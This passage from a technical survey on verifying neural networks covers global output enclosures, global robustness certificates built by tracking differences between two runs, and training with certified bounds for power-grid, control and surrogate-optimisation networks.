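|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
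| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not proved | not proved |

The number of state variables doesn't predict the time well. Cruise control has six and took half a second, but no tool solved docking, which has four. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the slow results on the unicycle and navigation problems to rotation. The set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle changes direction, and an upright box fits a rotated set badly, so CLIPPER needs more cuts. CORA, the fastest tool on those three problems, uses shapes that can rotate with the set.

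With 96 parts in each case, cutting at later time steps gave a final set of states 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control than cutting only the starting box, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. These guarantees hold only up to the last time step, whereas a barrier function's guarantee has no time limit.

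## Bounds valid for every input, and for every pair of inputs

Most of the methods so far produce two numbers, a lower and an upper limit on the output over a box. On an unbounded domain, such numbers may not exist. The running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), equals 2x₁ whenever x₁ ≥ |x₂|, so it has no upper limit on the whole plane. Two simpler functions, one below the network and one above it at every input, can still bound the output on such a domain. Even over a finite box, the two numbers don't show how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. That requires a different guarantee, global robustness, which bounds the difference between the outputs at any two nearby inputs.

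### Enclosing a network between simpler ones

Linear relaxation also puts one function below the network and one above it, but only within the chosen region. No linear function stays above f on the whole plane. Along the line x₁ = 0, f equals |x₂|, and a straight line steep enough to stay above |x₂| on one side falls below it on the other. Functions that enclose the network for every input therefore need ReLUs. Merging neurons is the usual way to keep these functions simpler than the original network.

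Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge groups of neurons within a layer and give each connection an interval of weights instead of a single weight. For any input, this interval network outputs the set of all values that weights chosen from the intervals can produce. Each interval spans the weights of the connections it replaces, multiplied by the number of merged neurons at the sending end. If one merged pair of neurons feeds another through weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11, the new connection gets 2 × [7, 11] = [14, 22]. To see why the multiplication is necessary, suppose two hidden neurons each copy an input of 1, and the output neuron adds them to give 2. A single merged neuron with an output weight of 1 would give only 1.

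Merging the two hidden neurons of the running example leaves ReLU(x₁ + wx₂), with w anywhere between −1 and 1, and an output weight of 2. This gives

2ReLU(x₁ − |x₂|) ≤ f ≤ 2ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|).

The enclosure is valid because the merged neuron can take the average of the two values it replaces, and twice the average is their sum. It is exact where x₂ = 0, but at (1, 1), where f is 2, it ranges from 0 to 4.

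The argument depends on the activation function. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) gives a counterexample with an activation that halves negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Two hidden neurons then have the values 1 and −0.5, and each feeds its own output. After merging, both outputs are non-negative multiples of the same neuron, so they can't have opposite signs, and the interval network's possible outputs don't include the true result. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove which activation functions make merging sound and suggest modifications for several that don't.

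In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build an ordinary network whose output is at least as high as the original's at every input. They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies, so that each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising its value always moves the final output in the same direction. They can then merge copies of the same kind within a layer into one neuron. If raising the copies raises the output, for example, the merged neuron takes the largest of their weights on each incoming connection. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

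Any verifier can check the small network. If the small network's output stays below the threshold, so does the original's. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program tries it on the original network. If the original is safe on that input, the program splits a merged neuron back up and repeats the check. On the aircraft networks, this made the verifier Marabou much faster in most cases.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also tested aircraft networks. Merging more neurons saved time but widened the computed range, and the choice of neurons also affected the range noticeably. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar limits over a given set of inputs. This is a natural choice, but it makes the smaller network valid only on that set.

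### Exact at one input and valid at all of them

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, introduced GINNACER, which makes the enclosure exact at one chosen input, the centre. It treats each layer as follows:

1. Compute every pre-activation z at the centre. If a neuron is on there, rewrite it using ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so that the remaining ReLU is off at the centre. Leave the other neurons alone. Every neuron now has the form t + ReLU(r), where t and r are linear in the layer's inputs and r is not positive at the centre.
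2. Use t as the lower bound, since a ReLU is never negative.
3. For the upper bound, put the neurons into groups. In each group, take the largest weight of r for each input and the largest bias, and call the resulting linear function R. The layer's inputs are never negative, so R is at least as large as every r in the group. Each neuron is therefore at most t + ReLU(R), and the whole group needs only one ReLU. Accept a group only if R is not positive at the centre.
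4. Pass the lower and upper values to the next layer using interval arithmetic.

The third step requires nonnegative values. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, but the network's inputs can be, so GINNACER adds a first layer that expresses the input x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

At the centre, the first layer receives exact numbers. Every R is zero or negative there, so ReLU(R) is 0 and both bounds equal t, the neuron's true value. The next layer therefore also receives exact numbers, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output. Further from the centre, the ReLUs in the upper bound become positive and the bounds separate.

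With (0.5, 0) as the centre, both neurons of the running example are on. After rewriting, t is x₁ + x₂ for one neuron and x₁ − x₂ for the other, and the shared function R is |x₂| − x₁. Adding the two neurons gives

2x₁ ≤ f ≤ 2x₁ + 2ReLU(|x₂| − x₁).

| Input | f | Interval network | GINNACER, centre (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| (10, 10) | 20 | [0, 40] | [20, 20] |
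| (0, 1) | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | [0, 0] | [−2, 2] |

GINNACER is exact wherever x₁ ≥ |x₂|, however far from the centre, but it is looser than the interval network at (−1, 1). Over the domain [−1, 1]², its upper function never exceeds 2, the true maximum of f, while the interval network's reaches 4. If the centre is moved to (−0.5, 0), GINNACER's upper function becomes 2ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|), the same as the interval network's. Enclosures from different centres all hold at every input, so one can intersect them.

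To prove a requirement over a box, one still has to maximise the upper function, which is itself a ReLU network. That was easy here because the function has only two inputs. In general, maximising it is another verification problem, though one with fewer ReLUs.

### Comparison with Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin's lines are valid only while every pre-activation stays within the limits used to draw them. For example, in the ball of radius 0.25 around (0.5, 0), the upper and lower bounds are both 2x₁. At (−1, 0), outside the ball, 2x₁ is −2 but f is 0. An input outside the region requires new limits and new lines, whereas GINNACER's functions are valid for every input.

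Fast-Lin's two lines are parallel, so they are the same distance apart throughout the ball. In the example with radius 0.5, the lines are 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₁ + 0.75, which are 0.75 apart even at the centre. The gap between GINNACER's bounds is 0 at the centre and grows to 1 at the corner (0, 0.5).

Manino and colleagues found a similar pattern on four trained networks: an aircraft network, a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, a network that processes recordings of machinery (ToyADMOS), and one that detects people in photographs (Visual Wake Words), with up to 4,608 neurons per layer. For each network they chose a centre, drew 10,000 random inputs on the surface of a cube around it, and recorded the largest width of the enclosure. They repeated this for cubes of different sizes. The two older global methods had as many neurons per layer as GINNACER had ReLUs, or slightly more where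 an equal number was impossible.

GINNACER's enclosures were several orders of magnitude narrower than those of the older methods, even far from the centre. They were narrower than Fast-Lin's near the centre and comparable further out, though on the photograph network Fast-Lin's were the narrowest of all at large distances. The comparison favours Fast-Lin, because Manino and colleagues recomputed its enclosure for every cube but kept the same GINNACER enclosure throughout. They say that GINNACER's widths are small only near the centre, so the method is far from giving a useful bound over a whole domain. The largest width among 10,000 random inputs can also be much smaller than the true largest width, especially for an image.

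The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, to evaluate each network or enclosure at one input. It excludes the time to build the enclosure.

| Method | Aircraft | Digits | Machine sounds | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| GINNACER | 0.8 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 13.7 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.4 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 52.3 |
| Interval network | 0.8 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 246 |
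| Elboher and colleagues' method | 10.9 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 1,270 |

Evaluating the enclosures took longer than running the original network, even though they have fewer ReLUs, because they carry two values for every neuron. The times varied widely between runs, so the small differences mean little. Building the enclosure was fastest with Fast-Lin, since the global methods compare pairs of neurons.

The number of ReLUs removed also varies. On a small test network with one input and two layers of 64 neurons, GINNACER kept 9 of the 64 ReLUs in the first layer and 55 of the 64 in the second. It can't merge ReLUs as freely as the older methods because every merged group must stay off at the centre.

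### Why two ranges do not bound a difference

A network is globally robust for a distance ε and a tolerance δ if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain whose corresponding coordinates differ by at most ε. A certificate for a ball covers only the pairs in which one input is a fixed point, usually a data point.

An output range can't show that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. In the running example, f lies between 0 and 2, which shows only that two outputs differ by at most 2, however close their inputs are. For inputs at most ε = 0.1 apart, the largest difference is 0.2.

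Bounding two copies of the network separately doesn't help much, even with the constraint that their inputs are close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the network from the running example, for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose both copies receive the same input. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is unstable, so each copy gets its own relaxation error. The calculation doesn't require the two errors to be equal, so the computed difference ranges from −1 to 1 although the true difference is 0.

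### Tracking the difference through the network

The remedy is to track the change in each neuron between the two runs. Let Δz be the change in a pre-activation and Δh the change in the ReLU's output. In a linear layer the biases cancel, so the changes in its inputs determine Δz through the same weights. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

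l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the same as the usual one for a ReLU. In the running example with ε = 0.1, both pre-activations change by at most 0.2, so Δh ≤ Δz/2 + 0.1 for each neuron. When we add them, the changes in x₂ cancel:

Δf ≤ Δx₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

This is the same calculation that gave f ≤ 3 over the whole domain, scaled down by a factor of ten. It places no limits on x₁ or x₂, so it holds for every pair of nearby inputs in the plane.

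A bound on how much f can differ between two nearby inputs also limits how large f can be over the whole box. Any point of [−1, 1]² can be reached from the origin, where f is 0, in ten steps that change each coordinate by at most 0.1. Each step raises f by at most 0.3, so f ≤ 10 × 0.3 = 3 throughout the box.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2023) adds these change variables between two copies of the network at every hidden neuron. In its small example, the output can change by at most 0.2 in either direction. A linear program that relaxes the copies separately bounds the change between −2.85 and 1.5, while one with the change variables bounds it between −0.275 and 0.275.

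For larger networks, they break the problem into a series of short subnetworks and treat a few selected ReLUs exactly. The table shows the largest output change their method could not rule out. The first three networks predict the fuel consumption of cars, with ε = 0.001, and the others classify digits, with ε = 2/255. The digit networks have no exact value available, so the table instead shows the largest change an attack found, for one of the ten outputs.

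| Neurons | True or observed change | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0583 (exact) | 0.0657 | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 0.0496 (exact) | 0.0653 | 1 s |
| 32 | 0.0481 (exact) | 0.0673 | 5 s |
| 1,416 | at least 0.347 | 0.578 | 4.8 h |
| 3,872 | at least 0.453 | 0.874 | 3.3 h |
| 5,824 | at least 0.519 | 1.521 | 3.5 h |

Reluplex took eight hours on the network with 16 neurons and did not finish within a day on the one with 32. On the largest network, the certified bound is nearly three times the change found by the attack, though the attack may have missed the worst pair of inputs.

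Wang and colleagues want these bounds for vehicles, which constantly meet new inputs and can't run a verifier on each one. In their example, a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and the controller is safe if the estimate is wrong by no more than 0.14. The largest error on unaltered images in the data set was 0.0730. The certificate shows that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568, for a total of 0.1298. Only the 0.0568 is proved for every image, so a new, unaltered image could produce an error above 0.0730.

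### Splitting on the sign of a change

When the bound on the change is too loose, branch and bound can tighten it. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, introduce SABRE, which splits on the sign of Δz instead of the sign of z. If Δz ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz, and if Δz ≤ 0, then Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0. Both pairs of bounds are tighter than the sloping lines.

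In the running example, there are four cases, depending on the signs of the two neurons' changes, Δz₁ and Δz₂. If both changes are non-negative, then Δf ≤ Δz₁ + Δz₂ = 2Δx₁ ≤ 0.2. If only one is non-negative, Δf is at most that change, which is at most 0.2. If neither is, Δf is at most 0. Together, the four cases prove the exact limit of 0.2.

This splitting can't always reach the exact answer, because the sign of Δz doesn't determine whether the neuron is on. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons always outputs 0. But even when we know Δx is positive, each neuron's change can be anything from 0 to Δx, so the computed difference can be as large as Δx.

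Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier verifier that tracks differences but does not split. The table shows how many problems RaVeN settled and how many more each kind of splitting settled. For splits on individual neurons, the table gives the better of two versions.

| Data | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splits on neurons | Added by SABRE |
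|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE did worse on the small photographs because it settled only 5 problems at the smallest ε, 1/256, while splitting individual neurons settled 16. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and splitting neurons settled 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences leave narrow ranges for Δz, so splitting those ranges gains little.

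More than 60 per cent of the problems were not settled within the time limits, which ranged from seven minutes to two hours. In the image problems, both inputs come from a ball around one image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256, so "global" here refers to all pairs within that ball rather than the whole input domain.

### Classifiers and their decision boundaries

A classifier that uses more than one label over a box can't give the same label to every two inputs within ε of each other. On the straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label has to change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together. A limit on the change in the scores doesn't have this problem, because the scores vary continuously.

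Athavale and colleagues use a definition that excludes inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. The softmax function converts the classifier's scores into probabilities, and the highest probability is its confidence. The asymmetric definition, from 2024, requires an input with confidence above a threshold τ to have the same label as every input within ε of it. The new symmetric definition requires the same label only if both inputs have confidence above τ, which suits a system that refers uncertain cases to a person.

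For example, suppose a classifier takes one input x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. Its label changes at x = 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| is above 1.10. For ε = 1.5, the asymmetric property fails because the inputs 1.101 and −0.399 are 1.5 apart and have different labels, and the first has high confidence. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.20 apart.

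Bounds on differences can establish these properties. Confidence above τ means that the leading score exceeds every other by more than m = ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.2 for τ = 0.9. Suppose the difference between any two scores changes by at most δ when the input moves by ε. Changing a confident input's label requires one of these differences to change by more than m, so the asymmetric property holds if δ ≤ m. Reaching a different label that is also confident requires a change of more than 2m, so the symmetric property holds if δ ≤ 2m. For δ = 2, the smallest values of τ that meet these conditions are about 0.88 for the asymmetric property and 0.73 for the symmetric one.

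### Differential zonotopes

The verifier TwoSafe tracks both inputs using variables that each range from −1 to 1. A zonotope is a set described by linear functions of such variables. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05p and y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05q.

The shared variable s moves both inputs together, and p and q move them apart. The difference between the inputs, 0.05(p − q), lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Together, the three variables cover exactly the pairs within [0, 1] that are at most 0.1 apart. Using only s would make x and y equal and miss every other pair. Giving x and y separate variables would include pairs that are too far apart, with differences of up to 1. TwoSafe passes x, y and their difference through the network together, then uses linear programs to check whether the two runs can have different labels with enough confidence.

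If the check fails, TwoSafe divides the problem by splitting one of the variables. Splitting s at 0 gives the ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], which overlap by ε, so every pair falls in at least one part. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and treating each half separately would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut.

Athavale and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 with a two-hour limit. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for ε = 0.001, after rescaling the inputs.

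| Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 (1.3 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Identifying particles | 16 | 80 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Aircraft advisories | 5 | 300 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Recognising human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |

The earlier verifier for the asymmetric property had handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. On the three larger networks here, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

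The number of inputs does not predict the difficulty of a proof. The activity network has 561 inputs, and TwoSafe proved its properties over the whole domain without any splits. The penalty on large weights during the network's training probably helped. With ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the network's symmetric property for a threshold of 0.9 and found a counterexample for 0.6. The aircraft network has only five inputs, but its symmetric proof at 0.6 took 168,798 splits. That proof covers only the distant, slow intruders of the first two aircraft properties, or about 1/5,000 of the domain.

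A proof of this kind is vacuous if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach it and found some for every network except the aircraft one. Whether an input reaches the threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged but makes the probabilities nearly equal, so no input reaches the threshold and the property holds trivially. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the network's confidence has some known relation to how often it is right.

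## Training and designing networks for tight bounds over the whole domain

The methods so far try to tighten the bounds of a finished network. One can also train the network so that its bounds are tight, or design it so that its range over a box is easy to compute.

### Adding the bound to the training loss

Training changes a network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, usually the average error on a set of examples. Each step uses the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. A closed-form bound consists of sums, products, quotients and maxima, so standard software can compute its gradient too. One can therefore add a penalty to the loss, such as

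λ · max(0, U − t),

where U is the computed upper bound over the whole domain, t is the permitted maximum, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the running example has an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

f = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂).

The original network has w = 1. The true maximum over [−1, 1]² is 2 for every w. Both pre-activations range from −(1 + w) to 1 + w, and adding the two upper lines gives f ≤ x₁ + 1 + w, which is at most 2 + w. With t = 2, the penalty is λw, so training pushes w towards 0, where the bound is exact.

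A penalty on violations at sampled inputs would have no effect here, because f never exceeds 2. A penalty on the bound over small balls around data points would not help either. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), both neurons are stable and the computed maximum is 1.2 for every w. Only the domain-wide penalty changes w, but it also changes the function. The original network gives f(0, 1) = 1, while with w = 0 the output no longer depends on x₂. Such changes can raise the error on the training examples, and λ sets the balance between that error and the penalty.

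### Networks that run a power grid

A grid operator has to choose how much each generator produces to minimize total cost while keeping every voltage, line current and generator within its limits. Engineers call this problem AC optimal power flow, and solving it exactly is slow. A neural network trained on solved cases gives an approximate answer much faster, but that answer may violate the limits.

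*Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) includes the worst violation in the training loss. This requires solving an optimisation problem during training, which was too slow for large grids. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) replaces that problem with CROWN's closed-form bound and uses four test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet.

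The inputs are the active and reactive power that each load draws. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Each input ranges from 60 to 100 per cent of its nominal value, so the domain is a box with 84 dimensions on the smallest grid and 1,006 on the largest. The box includes every combination of these values, such as half the loads at 60 per cent and the other half at 100. The training and test examples are less varied because Giraud and colleagues drew the loads with a correlation of 0.75, so they tend to rise and fall together.

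They compare two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers. The power network predicts the generators' active power and voltages, and a conventional solver then works out the state of the rest of the grid. Because the solver works by repeated approximation, back-substitution can't pass through it, and only the generator predictions can be bounded. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus as a complex number, and explicit formulas give everything else, so bounds can be computed for every limit in the grid. It is also 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the exact method, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

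### Magnitudes and products

Currents are linear in the voltages, so they need no relaxation. The size of a voltage or current with real part a and imaginary part b is √(a² + b²), which Giraud and colleagues bound above by

max(|a|, |b|) + (√2 − 1) · min(|a|, |b|)

and below by the larger of max(|a|, |b|) and (|a| + |b|)/√2. For a = 3 and b = 4, the true size is 5 and the bounds are 4.95 and 5.24. Neither is ever wrong by more than about 8 per cent. They contain only maxima, minima and absolute values, which ReLUs can express.

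Power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ ly + mx − lm.

Using the upper limits as well gives one more lower bound and two upper bounds. The four bounds together are called the McCormick relaxation. The error in the middle of the box is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both widths divides the error by four.

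The training schedule uses this. For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, the loss contains only errors and violations on the examples. It then adds penalties on the certified voltage and current violations, which narrow the ranges that enter the products. After pass 300, the loss also includes penalties on generator power. At pass 500, the program sets half of the weights to zero, as it does for the comparison networks trained without the penalties.

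The program updates the limits in the McCormick relaxation only every 50 passes. The weights change between updates, so the true values may fall outside those limits and the penalty may temporarily stop being a sound bound. This doesn't affect the final certificates, which Giraud and colleagues compute afterwards with alpha,beta-CROWN on the original equations.

### From yes or no to a worst case

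A verifier checks whether a violation always stays below a given threshold. Giraud and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest threshold it can prove. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 8. The verifier proves that the violation never exceeds 4, so 4 becomes the upper end. It then tries 2 and finds an input with a violation of 2.5, which becomes the lower end. At 3.25 it runs out of time. The search raises the lower end to 3.25 anyway, but leaves the upper end at 4. If the verifier then proves 3.625 and the search stops, that is the result.

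The result is always a sound upper bound because the upper end moves only after a proof. But after a timeout, the lower end is no longer a proved lower bound. In this example, the true worst case could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.625. The search had a limit of 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

### Sampled and certified violations

The table gives the largest violation of a generator's active power limits, first among 5,000 test examples and then as certified over the whole domain. One unit is normally 100 megawatts in these test grids.

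| Grid and network | Sampled, no penalty | Sampled, penalty | Certified, no penalty | Certified, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
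| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Without the penalty, the certified violation on the largest grid is about 29 times the grid's entire nominal load, so it says almost nothing about the network. The penalty reduces it by a factor of 820. For the power networks the reduction is between 45 and 89 per cent. (Giraud and colleagues put the smallest reduction at 55 per cent, but their own figures give 45.)

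The true worst case lies between the sampled and certified figures. For the voltage network on 118 buses, it is between 1.21 and 70.98 without the penalty and between 1.48 and 2.32 with it. The penalty makes the worst case much easier to bound, but we can't tell from these figures whether the worst case itself became smaller. With the penalty, the sampled violations of the voltage networks rose slightly on three of the four grids. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps the network learn the permitted solutions more precisely, but the samples don't support this.

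The penalty reduced the voltage networks' certified line violations from 10.96 to 0 on 57 buses and from 38.33 to 2.12 on 793. On the 57-bus grid, the smallest, no test example had broken the line limit even without the penalty, but with it the limit provably holds for every permitted load. The certified voltage violation on 793 buses fell from 53 to 0.35, which is still large because voltages normally stay within a few per cent of 1.

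The penalty averages over all components, so it can leave a few with large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70 per cent of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity, but one generator reached 10.83 per cent.

Clipping is an easier way to guarantee a range for some outputs. Giraud and colleagues point out that one can clip a generator's setting to its limits. In the running example, replacing f with 2 − ReLU(2 − f) proves an upper bound of 2 without changing any output in the domain. But if a generator's setting would exceed its limit, the rest of the grid has to make up the difference after clipping. An operator also can't clip a line current, because physics determines it, so penalties during training are more useful there.

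### The cost in accuracy and time

Giraud and colleagues score a predicted solution by how close its cost is to that of the exact solution. For the power networks, the penalty made no difference to this score. For the voltage networks, adding the penalty left the score at 97.2 per cent on 57 buses, lowered it from 99.9 to 98.8 on 118 and from 97.8 to 95.8 on 300, and raised it from 97.4 to 98.8 on 793.

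The voltages that the network predicts imply a certain power at each load, which may differ from the actual demand. On the largest grid, the average match across individual loads fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power, a problem that cost alone doesn't show. On the 300-bus grid, both figures improved slightly.

The penalty increased the training time of the voltage networks by 12 to 42 per cent. On the largest grid, for example, training took 28 hours instead of 20. The penalty added almost no training time for the power networks, which have fewer outputs and simpler formulas to bound.

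### Shrinking the domain

To measure the effect of the domain's size, Giraud and colleagues re-verified the networks trained with the penalty on smaller boxes, without retraining them. Each load ranges from 60 + d to 100 − d per cent of nominal, with d between 0 and 20. At d = 10, every side of the box is half its original length, so on the smallest grid the volume is 2⁸⁴ times smaller. At d = 20, the box is a single point, with every load at 80 per cent.

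The certified violations fell steadily as the box shrank, and nearly all of those for the power networks came close to zero. The largest remainder was 5 per cent of the full-domain figure, or about 0.8 units, for generator power on the 300-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute it mainly to the time limit. Most of the power networks' certified violations therefore come from the width of the domain, so an operator who needs only a narrower range of loads can get a much stronger guarantee.

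The certified violations for the voltage networks stayed large even over very small boxes. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the products and magnitudes that connect the predicted voltages to the other quantities. A line with very low reactance can also multiply a difference in voltage by 5,000, so an uncertainty of 0.001 in the voltage becomes an uncertainty of 5 in the current. But the same factor magnifies the network's prediction errors, so some of the remaining violations may be real. Running the network at the central point, where there is no relaxation error, would show how much of the violation at that point is real.

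A smaller box lowers the certified violation both by excluding inputs that break the limit and by tightening the bound. Suppose the running example must satisfy f ≤ 1 over [−s, s]², where the true maximum is 2s and the computed upper bound is 3s. Reducing s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the true violation from 1 to 0 and the certified violation from 2 to 0.5. The certified violation falls by 1.5, of which 1 comes from excluding those inputs and 0.5 from the tighter bound. The grid experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

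### Dividing the domain during training

Training can divide the box into smaller boxes and bound the output over each one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* for controllers with few state variables, because they find direct bounds over the whole box extremely loose. Their training examples are boxes that together cover the domain. After each pass, the program halves every box on which the bound still fails, splitting it along the input dimension that gives the lowest loss. The loss also includes the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each box.

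The aim is to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases from every state in a region around the resting point. This would be trivially true if the region were almost empty, so the loss also includes a term that favours a large region. After training, the verifier starts from the boxes that training produced and divides them further where necessary.

Shi and colleagues compared this with the previous best method, which trains on individual counterexamples. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times larger. When the controller received sensor readings instead of the full state, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times larger. Dividing the box is less promising for a grid with 1,006 inputs.

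### Networks inside optimisation problems

Engineers also use networks as surrogates, fast approximations of slow simulations, and then search for the input with the best output. This puts the whole network inside an optimisation problem over the input box. For a neuron with limits L < 0 < U, an on–off variable a selects the correct part of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ua and h ≤ z − L(1 − a).

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions together reduce to the usual upper line, h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L). The solver uses this relaxation to rule out combinations of on–off choices, so tighter limits and fewer unstable neurons make it faster.

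*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, by Calvin Tsay, adds penalties for these properties to the training loss. One is the average width U − L of the hidden neurons' bounds, computed by interval arithmetic over the whole input box. Another is the average of min(−L, U), which measures how far each neuron is from being stable and counts stable neurons as zero. A third is the gap between the network's output and the relaxed problem's answer at individual training inputs. Training around data points, by contrast, usually penalises only the bound on the final output.

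The table shows results for a standard test function with five inputs and many local minima, approximated by a network with five layers of 50 neurons. Each penalty has a weight of 10⁻⁴. The gap is the difference between the relaxed minimum and the true minimum. Solving stopped after 1,800 seconds.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Gap | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 1,956 | over 1,800 s |
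| Size of the weights | 204 | 33 | 1,042 s |
| Width of the limits | 94 | 1.1 | 3.8 s |
| Distance from stability | 108 | 1.9 | 26 s |
| Gap at training inputs | 250 | 0.00 | 21 s |
| Width and gap together | 88 | 0.01 | 0.5 s |

Penalising the gap alone almost eliminates it but leaves every neuron unstable, so many on–off choices remain for the solver. Penalising the widths as well removes most of those choices. Computing the widths takes only one extra interval calculation per training step, and penalising them alone made training take 1.4 to 2.5 times as long. Computing the gap requires solving a linear program, and the combined penalty made training take 4 to 10 times as long.

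Tsay reports how the penalties affect accuracy for three functions with two inputs. With five hidden layers and the small penalty weight, the test error was 22 per cent lower with the width penalty and 11 per cent lower with the combined one. A weight of 10⁻² made the error 11 times as large with the width penalty and 43 times as large with the combined one. Mild penalties may therefore prevent overfitting, while strong ones stop the network from learning the function.

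A fast solve can also be a sign that training has failed. In a problem of choosing which of 50 facilities to open, a strong penalty on weight size cut the solve time for a three-layer network from 18 seconds to 0.03. But the network's prediction error became about 11 times as large, because its output had become almost constant. The width penalty, by contrast, cut the solve time for a five-layer network from 702 seconds to 0.19 and slightly reduced the prediction error.

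### Monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. If every coordinate of x lies between the corresponding coordinates of l and u, we can move from l to x, and then from x to u, by only raising coordinates. Therefore

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

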